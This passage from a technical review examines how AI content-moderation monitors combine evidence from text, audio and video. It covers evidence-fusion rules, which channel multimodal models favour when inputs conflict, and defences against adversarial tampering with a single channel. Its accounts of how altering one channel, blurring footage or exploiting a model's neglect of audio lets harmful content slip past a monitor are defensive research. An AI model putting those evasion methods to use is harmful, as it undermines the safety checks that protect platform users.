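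Bayes' rule supports this reply because it gives the same result. If the categories are equally common and the detectors are independent given the category, the combined probabilities are proportional to 0.99 × 0 for violence, 0 × 0.99 for sexual content and 0.01 × 0.01 for harmless. Only the product for harmless is above zero, so its probability becomes 1 after rescaling. If each detector instead gives 0.98 to its first choice and 0.01 to each of the others, the products are 0.0098, 0.0098 and 0.0001, and the combined probabilities are about 0.497, 0.497 and 0.005.

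Discounting removes the zeros in a systematic way. The operator decides how far to trust a source, multiplies its masses by that figure and moves the rest to "undecided". At 90% trust, the audio detector has 0.891 on violence, 0.009 on harmless and 0.1 undecided, and the video detector has the same figures with sexual content in place of violence. Before rescaling, the products are:

- violence: 0.891 × 0.1 = 0.0891
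- sexual content: 0.1 × 0.891 = 0.0891
- harmless: 0.009 × 0.009 + 2 × (0.009 × 0.1) = 0.001881
- undecided: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

These add up to 0.190081, and dividing each by that total gives about 0.469 for violence, 0.469 for sexual content, 0.010 for harmless and 0.053 for undecided. The belief that the clip breaks one rule or the other is 0.94. Even at 99% trust, "harmless" would get only 0.015.

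Other researchers changed the rule instead of the inputs. Yager's rule adds the conflict to "undecided". Dubois and Prade's rule gives each conflicting product to the set containing both sources' answers, so a clash between violence and sexual content supports "violence or sexual content". *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* compares these rules on a version of Zadeh's case with 0.9 and 0.1. With 0.99 and 0.01, they give:

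| Method | Violence | Sexual content | Harmless | Violence or sexual content | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bayes' rule, equal base rates | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% trust, then Dempster's rule | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.053 |
| Yager's rule | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.9999 |
| Dubois and Prade's rule | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0 |
| Plain average | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 |

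Under Dubois and Prade's rule, the remaining 0.0198 goes to pairs that include "harmless". Yager's rule is the most cautious, but it discards the useful information that both detectors flagged the clip as breaking a rule. Sentz and Ferson (2002) survey other alternatives in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*. One of them, Smets' rule, skips the division and keeps K as a separate result, so an operator can see directly how much the detectors conflict.

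*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* rejects the idea that discounting can solve every problem beforehand, and argues that no theory establishes when the rule's output can be trusted. A monitor's operator is better placed than Zadeh's patient, because the operator can use labelled posts to measure how often each detector is wrong when it is confident. But an average error rate won't reveal that a particular clip's soundtrack is corrupt.

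A third reply, from Rolf Haenni, drops the assumption that only one diagnosis can be true. *DSmT*, a paper from the same rival school, objects that Zadeh's diagnoses excluded each other, so Haenni solved a different problem. The objection is fair for Zadeh's medical example, but Haenni's reply suits monitors better because a clip can be both violent and sexual. A monitor that makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each policy category avoids the paradox, since an alarm for violence doesn't contradict an alarm for sexual content.

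Zeros can still enter unnoticed when detectors cover different categories. Suppose a text detector covers only violence and harmless, and assigns them 0.4 and 0.6. The video detector assigns 0.9 to sexual content and leaves 0.1 undecided. Dempster's rule returns 0.4 for violence and 0.6 for harmless, as if the video detector didn't exist. *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* criticises the rule for this kind of "dictatorial power". The text detector's 0.6 actually means "not violent", so that mass belongs on {harmless, sexual content}. The rule then gives sexual content a mass of 0.84.

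### Bayesian and evidential classifiers on simulated aircraft

Peri compared the two approaches by simulation. Each of four target types operated in one of two equally likely modes, and each mode produced readings, such as a radio frequency, within its own range. The ranges overlapped, so one reading could fit several target types. In some runs the readings were spread evenly over their range, and in others they clustered in the middle. Peri tuned each classifier for one pattern or the other, so its model matched the readings in two cases and not in the other two.

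With masses taken from a standard textbook, the Bayesian classifier did better than the evidential (Dempster-Shafer) classifier in three of the four cases, including both where its model was right. After five readings, its probability of a correct answer averaged 0.70, against 0.58 for the evidential classifier. But its results also varied more between cases, with a spread of 0.36 against 0.19. The exception was the case where the classifiers expected clustered readings and got evenly spread ones. The Bayesian classifier would then treat a reading near the edge of the range as almost impossible for the true target and nearly rule that target out, much as the detectors do in Zadeh's example.

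Peri then changed how the evidential classifier turned readings into masses and repeated two of the cases. The classifiers tied on average when their model was right, and the evidential one did slightly better when the model was wrong. The method of assigning masses therefore mattered about as much as the choice of theory.

The readings were simple simulations, and Peri didn't test what happens when one sensor contradicts another. Still, the result suggests that monitors should use different methods for familiar and new content. Where an operator has enough labelled posts to measure each detector's errors, the log-odds rule described earlier makes full use of those measurements. On new kinds of content, the measured errors may no longer apply, and a method that leaves some mass undecided is less likely to be confidently wrong.

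### Networks that report their own uncertainty

A neural network can learn to output masses directly. In trusted multi-view classification, which Han and colleagues introduced in 2021, a separate network for each channel produces an amount of evidence e for each category, with zero as the minimum. For N categories, the program calculates

S = N + total evidence, b = e / S for each category, and u = N / S

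Here b is the mass on a category and u is the mass left undecided. A network that finds no evidence gives u = 1. An ordinary classifier can't do this, because its probabilities must add up to 1 over the categories even when the input is pure noise.

Han and colleagues combined the channels with Dempster's rule, which causes problems when they conflict. Suppose a text network outputs 8 units of evidence for "harmless" and an audio network outputs 8 for "harmful". With two categories, S is 10, so each network assigns 0.8 to its verdict and leaves 0.2 undecided. K is 0.64, and the combined masses are 0.16/0.36, or 0.44, for each verdict and 0.04/0.36, or 0.11, for undecided. The undecided share has fallen from 0.20 to 0.11 even though the two networks contradict each other. When masses are only on single categories and "undecided", Dempster's rule never leaves more undecided than the more certain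 source did.

Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed a method for conflicting views that averages the evidence, so in this example each verdict gets 0.4 and 0.2 stays undecided. The method measures conflict separately, by multiplying the difference between the two networks' probabilities by how certain each network is. If each network's undecided mass is split evenly, their probabilities of harm are 0.1 and 0.9, and the conflict is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. If the text network were 90% undecided, the conflict would be much smaller, as it should be when one network has little evidence.

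The hard part of building a monitor is training each channel's network to output high uncertainty when its channel contains little evidence. A bland caption is no evidence that the video is harmless, so the text network should output little evidence either way. Han and colleagues trained every channel's network on the label of the whole item, which in a monitor would train the text network to treat some bland captions as harmful and most as harmless. Separate labels for each channel, such as those Palaskar and colleagues collected for images and texts, would suit a monitor better. The uncertainty is itself a network's output, so it can also be wrong on content unlike the training data.

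### Which channel multimodal models follow

Joint models resolve conflicts between channels by rules that nobody wrote down. Researchers have tried to infer these rules by giving models contradictory inputs and recording which channel the answers follow. The tests measure answers to factual questions, not safety judgments, and use general-purpose models. But one of those models is Qwen2.5-Omni, the base model for both OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni.

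When text and audio conflict, models often follow the text. In *When Audio and Text Disagree* (2025), Qwen-Audio-Chat answered 87.8% of questions about recordings correctly, but only 1.7% when a written description contradicted the sound. However, the prompt presented the description as derived from the audio, which gave the model a reason to rely on it.

*When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (Billa, 2026) tested models on 57,602 recordings in eight languages, each paired with a transcript that had one detail wrong, such as "five cats" for "three cats". The prompt warned that the transcript might be incorrect and told the model to answer from what it heard. Gemini 2.0 Flash still followed the text in 16.6% of cases, GPT-4o in 23.2%, Ultravox in 48.8% and Qwen2-Audio in 63.2%. The rate also varied by language, with Gemini following the text in 8.1% of English cases and 31.8% of Chinese ones.

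Billa then replaced the recording with an automatic transcript, so that Gemini and GPT-4o had to choose between two texts. They followed the wrong one in only 1.6% and 0.9% of cases, respectively. Gemini answered 97.2% of questions correctly from the audio alone, so errors in understanding the audio can't explain the gap. This favours converting evidence to text, since a model may weigh two pieces of evidence better when both are in words, but only where the evidence is in the words themselves. Billa also counted only recordings in which the speech recogniser got the disputed detail right.

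Some models favor the image when channels disagree. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (Yan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten omni-modal models on examples that combined a text, an image and a sound, each representing something different, and asked what each example was mainly about. Eight of the ten chose the image more than half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the image in 72% of cases and the text in 7%. Every model chose the audio in less than 21% of cases. A monitor with the same bias would give the menacing voice in the bus-stop clip little weight if the picture looked ordinary.

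*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) found that text mattered most. The researchers began with video, audio and text about the same thing, such as a barking dog, and replaced one at a time. Wrong text lowered accuracy by 19.5 percentage points on average, wrong video by 6.1 and wrong audio hardly at all. The two studies' results may differ because Al Nazi and colleagues used written passages, which can carry more detail than the one-sentence statements that Yan and colleagues used. Both studies found that models neglect audio.

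Even the order of the inputs can determine which one a model follows. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave 13 models two contradictory passages, one as text and the other as a picture of text. On one dataset, swapping the order reversed the overall preference of eight models. The researchers scored preference from −100 (always the text) to +100 (always the image), leaving out answers that followed neither. Qwen2.5-Omni scored −43 when the image came first and +44 when the text did, so it tended to follow whichever passage came last. A monitor's verdict may therefore depend on whether it receives the caption or the video first, which its operator can check by running the same items in both orders.

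Quality matters as well. *When Modalities Conflict* (2025) explains a model's choice as a contest between how uncertain it is about each channel and a built-in preference for one of them. Measurements by Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, fit this account. They paired images with contradictory text and blurred the images step by step:

| Qwen3-VL-8B | Original image | Strongest blur |
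|---|---|---|
| Correct from the image alone | 85.4% | 65.1% |
| Follows the image against the text | 47.3% | 3.2% |
| Follows the text against the image | 42.2% | 84.7% |

Favouring the clearer source is generally sensible, and a model that always followed the more reliable one would switch just as sharply. But it is dangerous in a monitor, because real violence often reaches a platform as shaky, low-resolution phone footage, and the monitor may trust a clear, neutral caption instead.

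When channels contradict each other, these models decline to answer less often than people do. When Al Nazi and colleagues made all three channels show unrelated things, people declined in about 98% of cases. Models asked to answer directly declined in 14% to 81%, depending on the model and the material. Their confidence fell as the channels became less consistent, but far more slowly than their accuracy. In the most extreme case, Gemini 2.5's accuracy on the synthetic clips fell from 96.5% with consistent channels to 70.5% with two replaced, while its average confidence fell only from 99.7% to 98.5%. An operator therefore can't rely on a joint model's low confidence to reveal conflicts. *C³PO* (2026) likewise found Gemini 3.1 Pro far behind people on conflicting inputs, even though a Gemini model had generated the test items, which may have helped it.

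### Instructions and training that change the choice

Prompt wording can make a model less likely to follow a misleading transcript. When Billa told Gemini that the transcript had been deliberately corrupted, the rate at which it followed the text fell from 19.0% to 3.8% on English and Japanese recordings. Telling it to ignore the transcript completely reduced the rate less, to 7.9%. Making it write out the audio before answering raised the rate to 33%, so a monitor that first produces its own transcript could rely less on the sound.

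Pan and colleagues identified 30 attention heads, the components that control which parts of the input the model draws on, and adjusted them to favour one channel. Qwen3-VL then followed the image in 79.5% of conflicts, compared with 61.1% when they only instructed it to. The method requires someone to specify which channel to trust. A hospital can decide that a scan outranks a note, but a content monitor has no such ranking because the harm may be in any channel.

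Their way of detecting conflict is more useful here. They ran the model once with only the image and once with only the text, then compared the two sets of likely answers. They counted similarity below a threshold as a conflict, and set that threshold using 200 examples. A monitor's operator could similarly run a joint model on each channel alone and then on all the channels together. For an item with four channels, that takes five runs instead of one.

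Training a model on conflicting channels also helps somewhat. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) tested an omni-modal model on 510 cases in which the audio and the image supported opposite answers. Training on all four combinations of two sounds and two images raised the share of cases in which the model followed the audio from 42.8% to 61.3%. Training on conflicts in only one direction gave 45.1%, and modality dropout, which hides a channel at random, gave 43.8%. These rates count unreadable answers as failures, but the full set of combinations still did best with those answers excluded. The mushroom case needed the same kind of training data.

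### Three policies tested on two clips

An operator with separate scores for each channel can average them, use the highest one, or refer the item for another look when they disagree. The bus-stop clip scores 0.02 for its caption, 0.05 for its frames and 0.40 for its voice. A broadcaster's report on the shelling of a town scores 0.03 for its caption, 0.95 for its footage of the wounded and 0.20 for its soundtrack, and the platform's policy permits news reporting. The monitor flags an item at 0.7, or refers it for another look when the highest and lowest scores are at least 0.3 apart.

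| Policy | Bus-stop clip (harmful) | News clip (permitted) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.16, passes: a miss | 0.39, passes: correct |
| Most alarmed channel | 0.40, passes: a miss | 0.95, flagged: a false alarm |
| Refer conflicts | Gap of 0.38, referred | Gap of 0.92, referred |

Averaging gets the news clip right by accident. With three channels, if one detector gives a score of 1 and the other two give 0, the average is only 0.33. The monitor would therefore also pass the same footage if a supporter of the attack posted it with an equally bland caption. Using the highest score instead catches that post but can never clear the broadcaster's, just as Mercari's rule can't clear the sealed DVD.

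Dempster's rule doesn't solve the problem with the news clip either. Suppose the operator trusts the video detector 90%, and the text detector assigns 0.05 to "harmless" and leaves the rest undecided because a caption reveals little about the footage. The combined mass on "harmful" is still about 0.85. That fairly summarizes the evidence that the clip shows violence, but a harm score doesn't record whether the clip reports the violence or celebrates it.

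Referral is the only one of the three that treats the two clips as unresolved, and how well it works depends on who reviews them. The reviewer needs the original channels, because a transcript would again remove the tone from the bus-stop clip. If the reviewer is a joint model, it may rely too heavily on one channel, so the operator should ask it specific questions, such as whether the caption reports, mocks or endorses what the footage shows. If its answer changes when the inputs are reordered, the operator should send the item to a person. If nobody can review the item in time, the default should depend on how harmful a miss would be compared with a false alarm.

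The choice of conflict measure also matters, because K can be well above 0 even when two detectors agree exactly. For detectors that give harm probabilities p and q, K equals p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), so it is 0.5 when both probabilities are 0.5. The difference between the probabilities is 0 in that case, but it ignores how much evidence each is based on. Xu and colleagues' measure accounts for this by including each detector's certainty.

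In the bus-stop clip, discarding the channel that disagrees with the rest would be a mistake, because that channel is the voice, which contains the threat. Discarding the outlier makes sense when a single sensor is faulty.

A low gap also doesn't guarantee that an item is harmless. The bus-stop clip barely qualifies for referral, and only because the voice sounds menacing. In the mushroom case, every text and every photo looks equally harmless alone, so the detectors agree and the monitor refers nothing. An operator who sends a joint judge only the items on which the detectors disagree will miss the harms that most need joint review. Sending the judge a random sample of the other items as well would at least let the operator estimate how many such harms get through.

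## Does tampering with one channel do more damage to a joint model than to separate detectors?

Channels sometimes disagree because of a single-channel attack, in which someone deliberately alters one channel and leaves the others intact. Experiments give only weak support to the idea that the intact channels protect the monitor. They disagree about whether separate detectors are safer because the ones on intact channels keep working normally. The weight a model puts on the altered channel, and whether anything limits that weight, explain the results better than the fusion point does.

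Most of the evidence comes from action recognition, sentiment analysis and driving. No one appears to have tested a joint monitor and a set of separate detectors against the same single-channel attacks.

### Opposite results from two studies

Researchers usually measure this damage with adversarial perturbations. These are small changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that a program calculates to cause as much error as possible. They show the worst damage that changes within a set limit can do, and ordinary noise rarely does as much.

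In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) found late fusion far more robust than early fusion when one input was altered. They used UCF-101, which contains short videos of 101 human actions, and treated two to five frames of each video as separate inputs. Their early-fusion model joined the frames into one large picture before processing them. Their late-fusion model processed each frame alone and averaged the outputs. The table shows accuracy with all frames intact and with one altered.

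| Frames | Early, intact | Early, one altered | Late, intact | Late, one altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.7% | 16.3% | 72.4% | 46.9% |
| 3 | 70.2% | 20.8% | 73.0% | 62.0% |
| 4 | 68.3% | 20.0% | 74.0% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 70.9% | 22.5% | 73.5% | 67.0% |

Going from two frames to five raised the late model's accuracy under attack by 20 points, but the early model's by only six. In the late model, the extra intact frames cut the altered frame's share of the average from a half to a fifth.

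The same researchers also compared the designs on CMU-MOSI, a set of filmed movie reviews that a model must classify as positive or negative. The early-fusion model was 15.9% accurate when they altered the audio, 18.2% when they altered the video and 27.5% when they altered the text. The late-fusion model was 56.9%, 51.2% and 39.1% accurate under the same attacks. Guessing gives 50%, so the late-fusion model was more robust only in that two of the three attacks left it near chance, while all three made the early-fusion model wrong most of the time.

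Shaojie Wang, Wu and colleagues found the opposite ranking in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020), which tested cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. They built two versions of the YOLOv4 object detector and trained both from scratch on driving scenes from the self-driving-car company Waymo. The early version received colour and distance as layers of a single image. The late version had a separate encoder for each sensor, then joined their features and passed them to shared layers.

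On intact data, the early-fusion model had a mean average precision of 0.361 and the late-fusion model 0.350. This metric runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a model finds and locates objects. A camera-only model scored 0.322 and a lidar-only model 0.238. When the alterations covered the whole camera image, early fusion held up substantially better than late fusion. When they covered only the cars in the image, or affected the lidar data, the two designs were nearly equal. Both generally withstood attacks on one sensor better than a model that had only that sensor. The test set had only 202 frames, but the results were similar on KITTI, another driving dataset.

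### What "late" meant in each experiment

Shaojie Wang and colleagues' late version is feature-level fusion by the sensor engineers' definition, so their study doesn't test separate detectors. The late model on MOSI may also have fused features, since its scores under attack almost match those that Yang and colleagues report elsewhere for a model that joins features (56.9%, 51.2% and 39.5%). Only the UCF-101 experiment clearly combined finished outputs.

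Combining finished outputs didn't guarantee robustness either. Yang and colleagues tested robustness on EPIC-Kitchens, a collection of clips people filmed while cooking. The model must name the verb and object of each action from the picture, motion and sound. A model that joined features from separate encoders fell from 30.2% accuracy to about 0, whichever channel they altered. A model that averaged the outputs of three separate networks also fell, from 27.6% to about 0. Keeping the combining step secret gave almost no protection, since alterations calculated without knowledge of it still left both models below 1%.

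One likely reason is that these networks averaged raw scores, which have no upper or lower limit. Suppose three detectors each give a harmful post a 90% chance of harm, which corresponds to a raw score of about 2.2. Tampering then drives one detector's raw score down to −20:

- The average raw score is (2.2 + 2.2 − 20)/3 = −5.2, which corresponds to a 0.5% chance of harm.
- The average probability is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0)/3 = 0.6.

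One channel can outweigh any number of others in the first calculation, but can change the result by at most a third in the second. If the UCF-101 model averaged probabilities, that would help explain why it withstood the tampering.

The tasks also differ in redundancy. Frames from one video show nearly the same scene, so almost any intact frame supports the right answer. In EPIC-Kitchens, the channels carry more separate information. Accuracy is 18.7% with the picture alone, 19.0% with motion, 12.1% with sound, and 30.2% with all three. But low redundancy can't explain a fall to zero, because models that never received the altered channel reached 21.9% to 25.6%. Redundancy also helps only if the combining step can rely on the intact inputs. On KITTI, each of the three inputs alone was enough to find cars with an average precision of at least 87%, yet altering one input cut the joined-feature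 model from 93.5% to between 1.6% and 14.3%.

The alterations also aren't directly comparable. A brightness change in a picture, a replaced word in a sentence and a shifted lidar point have no common unit, so a channel may look fragile because the researchers allowed larger changes to it. The way a model processes its input also affects how vulnerable it is. Shaojie Wang and colleagues converted the lidar points into a depth picture, which smoothed out part of the tampering. AVOD, an object detector that uses a bird's-eye map and preserves each point's shift, was much more vulnerable to altered lidar data.

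### Shielding, cross-checking and weight

Yang and colleagues suggest that late fusion protects the intact channels when one is altered. In an early-fusion model, the inputs mix from the first layers, so the alteration also distorts what the model extracts from the intact channels. Separate encoders prevent this, but the altered channel can still dominate the final step, as it did on EPIC-Kitchens.

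Shaojie Wang and colleagues offer no comparable explanation for early fusion's advantage. A network that receives colour and distance for the same point could learn features that depend on both, so changing the colour alone would have less effect. They did find that altering the lidar data on KITTI barely affected the early version, and took this as a sign that it made little use of lidar. That could explain its resistance to lidar tampering but not to camera tampering, because a model that relies mainly on the camera should be more vulnerable to changes in the camera data.

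A mathematical account puts the emphasis elsewhere. *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference* (2024) derives a lower limit on the size of alteration needed to change a verdict. The limit depends on each channel's margin, meaning how clearly the channel favours the right answer, and on the weight the model gives that channel. *Multimodal Negative Learning* (2025) extends the result to late fusion and concludes that larger margins make the whole model more robust. A simplified version shows why. Suppose a model adds three weighted margins, w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃, and is right when the total is positive. If an alteration of size d to channel 1 can reduce m₁ by at most s₁ × d, the verdict is safe as long as

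d < (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃) / (w₁s₁)

With weights of 1, margins of 2 and s₁ = 12, the limit is 6/12, or 0.5. Doubling the weight on channel 1 lowers the limit to 8/24, or 0.33, without changing the fusion point.

Recent measurements fit this account. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models that combine a camera with radar. They blurred or distorted the camera image in some tests and corrupted the radar data in others. Strong blur cut the score of a detector called CRN by a quarter, from 0.473 to 0.353, while deleting 70% of the radar points cut it by only 3%, from 0.575 to 0.559. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the models rely on the camera and how they filter radar readings and give them less weight.

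In those tests, the point at which a model fused its inputs predicted little about how much its error grew. Vertical motion blur raised the only late-fusion model's average error in estimating distance to 4.3 times its normal value, and raised the errors of two mid-level models to 5.1 and 2.7 times theirs. The study includes no early-fusion model because the researchers found none with public code. Its alterations imitate dirt, vibration and an added lens, and were not calculated to cause the largest possible error.

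A model that hardly uses a channel will look robust to tampering with it. Many general-purpose models give little weight to sound when channels conflict, so a monitor built on one might score well in a test with altered audio, but it would also miss the menacing voice in the bus-stop clip.

*When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (Ma, 2026) compared early and late fusion in models that predicted whether the price of gold would rise the next day. The models received two pictures made from the same price history, a price chart and a grid of technical indicators. Ma scored them from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (chance) to 1 (always right).

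| Model | Intact | Chart altered | Indicators altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, early fusion | 0.089 | −0.104 | −0.094 |
| Small network, late fusion | 0.121 | −0.029 | 0.084 |
| ResNet-18 (larger), late fusion | 0.095 | −0.774 | −1.000 |

Late fusion did better in the small network, but in the larger one it gave the wrong answer every time after the indicators changed. Ma's late-fusion models combine features, as Shaojie Wang and colleagues' did, but the ranking of fusion methods was reversed, so different meanings of "late" can't fully explain the disagreement. These models barely beat chance on intact data, so they are weak evidence about how a working monitor would behave.

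Mapping several kinds of input into one shared representation doesn't solve the problem either. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025) reports tests of three models that do this, ImageBind, LanguageBind and UniBind. All three did well on intact images and poorly on altered ones, and their robustness varied by type of input.

Researchers could settle the question for monitors by adding tampering to the controlled comparison of fusion points that is still missing. They would alter one channel at a time, choosing strengths that damage each channel's own detector equally. They would need separate results for harm that appears in several channels, in one channel, or only in the combination. To test the shielding explanation, they could run the joint network on an altered item but replace the network's internal features for the intact channels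 with those from the unaltered item. If most of the lost accuracy returned, Yang and colleagues would be right about the cause.

### Adversarial training and its side effects

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers add calculated alterations to the training data. Shaojie Wang and colleagues found that it removed most of the gap between early and late fusion, partly by making the early version worse. After training on altered camera images, the early version's score on intact data fell from 0.361 to 0.200. The early version also became less robust to altered images, except at alteration strengths where every model failed. The late version became more robust, but only when the alterations covered the whole image.

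Training a model to resist tampering with one sensor also made it more vulnerable through the other. Models trained on altered camera images lost much of their resistance to altered lidar data, and those trained on altered lidar data usually became somewhat more vulnerable through the camera. A model that learns to rely less on the camera may rely more on lidar, which would make lidar tampering more effective, although the study doesn't test this. The side effects were smaller when the training alterations covered only the cars. Training on altered data from both sensors at once avoided much of the harm but improved robustness only slightly. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of risks to robots and vehicles, still treats this side effect as something designers of fusion models must plan for.

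Yang and colleagues tried adversarial training on the movie reviews. The model reached 69.9% to 74.4% accuracy with one channel altered, but only 61.2% with everything intact, compared with 79.8% under ordinary training. It may have done better on altered inputs because it learned to use traces of the alterations as clues. A monitor handles mostly untampered content, so the lower accuracy on intact inputs would apply to nearly every item. After hardening one channel of a monitor, developers should retest all the others and measure the error rates on ordinary posts again.

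### Odd-one-out fusion

Yang and colleagues' own defence leaves the encoders alone and changes the way the model combines their features. For k channels, it works as follows:

1. Separate encoders, which the developers have already trained on intact data, turn each channel into features.
2. An "odd-one-out" network compares the features and gives k + 1 probabilities. There is one for each channel being the altered one, and one for no alteration at all.
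3. Another k + 1 small networks combine the features. One uses every channel, and each of the others leaves out a different channel.
4. The model adds up the k + 1 results, weighting each by the matching probability.

In symbols, the combined result is

z = o₁e₁ + o₂e₂ + … + o₍ₖ₊₁₎e₍ₖ₊₁₎

where oᵢ is the probability that channel i is the altered one, and eᵢ comes from the combiner that never receives channel i. The last term covers the case with no alteration. If the network is 90% sure that someone has altered the audio, 90% of the weight goes to a combiner that ignores the audio.

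During training, a program alters each channel of each item in turn. The odd-one-out network learns to identify the altered channel, and the combiners learn to give the right answer despite the change. The encoders don't change, which saves computation. On KITTI, the trainable parts make up about 3% of the model's parameters.

| Task | Joined features, intact | Joined features, one altered | Odd-one-out, intact | Odd-one-out, one altered | Model built without the altered channel |
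|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens actions (accuracy) | 30.2% | 0% | 31.4% | 16.8–22.1% | 21.9–25.6% |
| KITTI cars (average precision) | 93.5% | 1.6–14.3% | 90.6% | 85.1–89.8% | 90.4–93.2% |
| MOSI reviews (accuracy) | 79.8% | 39.5–56.9% | 82.0% | 66.1–73.2% | 69.8–78.6% |

The ranges cover attacks on different channels, and Yang and colleagues calculated the alterations with full knowledge of the defence. The results come fairly close to the last column, which shows how well a model performs when it is given the correct channel to ignore.

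The odd-one-out network worked best where the channels overlap most. It classified 94% to 98% of KITTI inputs correctly. On EPIC-Kitchens, it found the altered channel in 73% to 89% of cases but wrongly reported tampering in 33% of intact clips.

Detection produced only part of the improvement. When Yang and colleagues replaced the trained odd-one-out network with a random one, accuracy fell back to 0% on EPIC-Kitchens but stayed at 62% to 74% on the movie reviews. Most of the gain on the reviews therefore probably came from training the combiners on altered examples.

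They also tried comparing each channel's final output, such as its class scores, instead of its features. On EPIC-Kitchens, the network then recognised the altered channel in only 41% to 55% of cases. Reducing a channel to a score therefore seems to discard evidence of tampering. An operator who combines only scores could still keep each detector's internal features for a separate tampering check.

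### Balancing the sources

Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, showed how a model can be perfect on intact data and still depend dangerously on one source. Suppose the right answer is

y = z₁ + 3z₂ + 4z₃

Source 1 contains z₁ and z₃, and source 2 contains z₂ and z₃. A model can take the shared quantity z₃ from either source, and its answers are exact as long as the two weights on z₃ add up to 4. If we add independent noise with a variance of 1 to every value in one source, the expected squared error is the sum of the squared weights on that source.

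| Weights on z₃ (source 1, source 2) | Error on intact data | Noise in source 1 | Noise in source 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 9 + 16 = 25 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 9 + 4 = 13 |
| 3 and 1 | 0 | 1 + 9 = 10 | 9 + 1 = 10 |

No test on intact data could distinguish these models. The worst case is least damaging when a model reads most of the shared evidence from source 1, rather than splitting it evenly, because source 2 already matters more through z₂.

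Kim and Ghosh turned this into a training loss that counts only the most damaging source:

loss = maximum over i of L(y, f(x₁, …, xᵢ + noise, …, xₖ))

Here f is the model and L is the ordinary training loss. Training alternates between an ordinary update on intact data and an update on noisy data. For the noisy update, the program adds noise to one source at a time, calculates the loss for each, and trains the model on the case with the highest loss. A variant that needs less computation cycles through the sources instead of searching for the highest loss.

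Tests of the method used the AVOD detector with camera and lidar data from KITTI. With random noise in whichever source reduced accuracy more, average precision on the easiest cars was 47.4%. Training on noise in both sources at once raised it to 61.5%, and the worst-source loss raised it to 71.7%. Performance on intact data hardly changed for these cars but fell from 72.7% to 67.1% at the medium difficulty level.

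Kim and Ghosh also designed a layer that learns which features to mix across sources, and it reached 62.0% without being trained on noise. But random noise is much milder than a calculated alteration. When Yang and colleagues trained this layer on calculated alterations, it kept only 7% to 12% accuracy on EPIC-Kitchens and 4% to 9% average precision on KITTI cars.

Balancing can only redistribute evidence that several sources share. In the example, nothing reduces the 9 that comes from z₂, because source 1 has no substitute for z₂. Likewise, if only the voice conveys a threat, balancing can't shift the monitor's reliance to another channel.

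### Limits on one channel's influence

Another defence is to limit how far a wrong channel can move the result. Yes-or-no verdicts do this automatically. Under the log-odds rule, the text detector in the earlier worked example adds 2.9 when it fires and subtracts 2.25 when it doesn't, so tampering with the text can change the sum by at most about 5.1. Raw scores preserve more evidence but lack this protection. An operator can keep most of the evidence and most of the protection by using raw scores and capping each channel's contribution.

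Gao, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Training-Free Robust Multimodal Learning via Sample-Wise Jacobian Regularization*, calculate a separate limit for each item. They start from a common late-fusion rule, which multiplies the channels' probabilities for each category and divides by the category's frequency. They show that this is equivalent to adding the channels' raw scores and subtracting the logarithm of that frequency, so the rule has the same weakness as averaging raw scores.

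Before the addition, their method multiplies the suspect channel's raw scores by a table of weights. It chooses the weights to satisfy two aims, making the final probabilities less sensitive to that channel and changing its scores as little as possible. A setting γ between 0 and 1 sets the balance. Gao and colleagues prove that an alteration of size d can't move the final probabilities by more than

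l × √(γK / (2(1 − γ))) × d

where K is the number of categories and l measures how sharply the channel's features can react to a change in its input. For two categories, the limit is l × d when γ is 0.5 and a third of that when γ is 0.1. For a deep network, l can be so large that the guarantee means little in practice.

On a dataset of digits presented as images and speech, the method raised accuracy with noisy audio from 80.4% to 84.5%, and accuracy on intact data from 93.6% to 94.7%. But Gao and colleagues applied it only to the channel they had altered themselves. A monitor's operator doesn't know which channel has been tampered with, and limiting all of them would also weaken the evidence from the intact channels.

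*MMCert* (Yanting Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) is the first defence with a proven guarantee for models that read several channels. It runs the model many times, each time on a random sample of every channel's elements, such as pixels or short stretches of sound, and takes a vote. If an attacker has changed only a few elements, most samples contain none of them. Suppose a recording has 100 stretches of sound, 2 of them altered, and each sample keeps 10. The chance a sample misses both is (90 × 89)/(100 × 99), or 81%. Tampering can then change at most 19% of the votes, so a verdict with a large enough majority is safe.

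### Why a monitor can't just drop the odd channel

A car loses little information by leaving out the channel that disagrees with the others, because its camera, radar and lidar all observe the same road. In a post, that channel may be the one that shows the harm, like the voice in the bus-stop clip. A defence that excluded the voice would lower that clip's average score from 0.16 to 0.035.

Such a defence can confuse a post whose harm lies in one channel with a harmless post that has one altered channel. The false reports of tampering on EPIC-Kitchens show how easily this happens when channels carry different information. The training makes the problem worse because it rewards the model for ignoring a channel that contradicts the rest.

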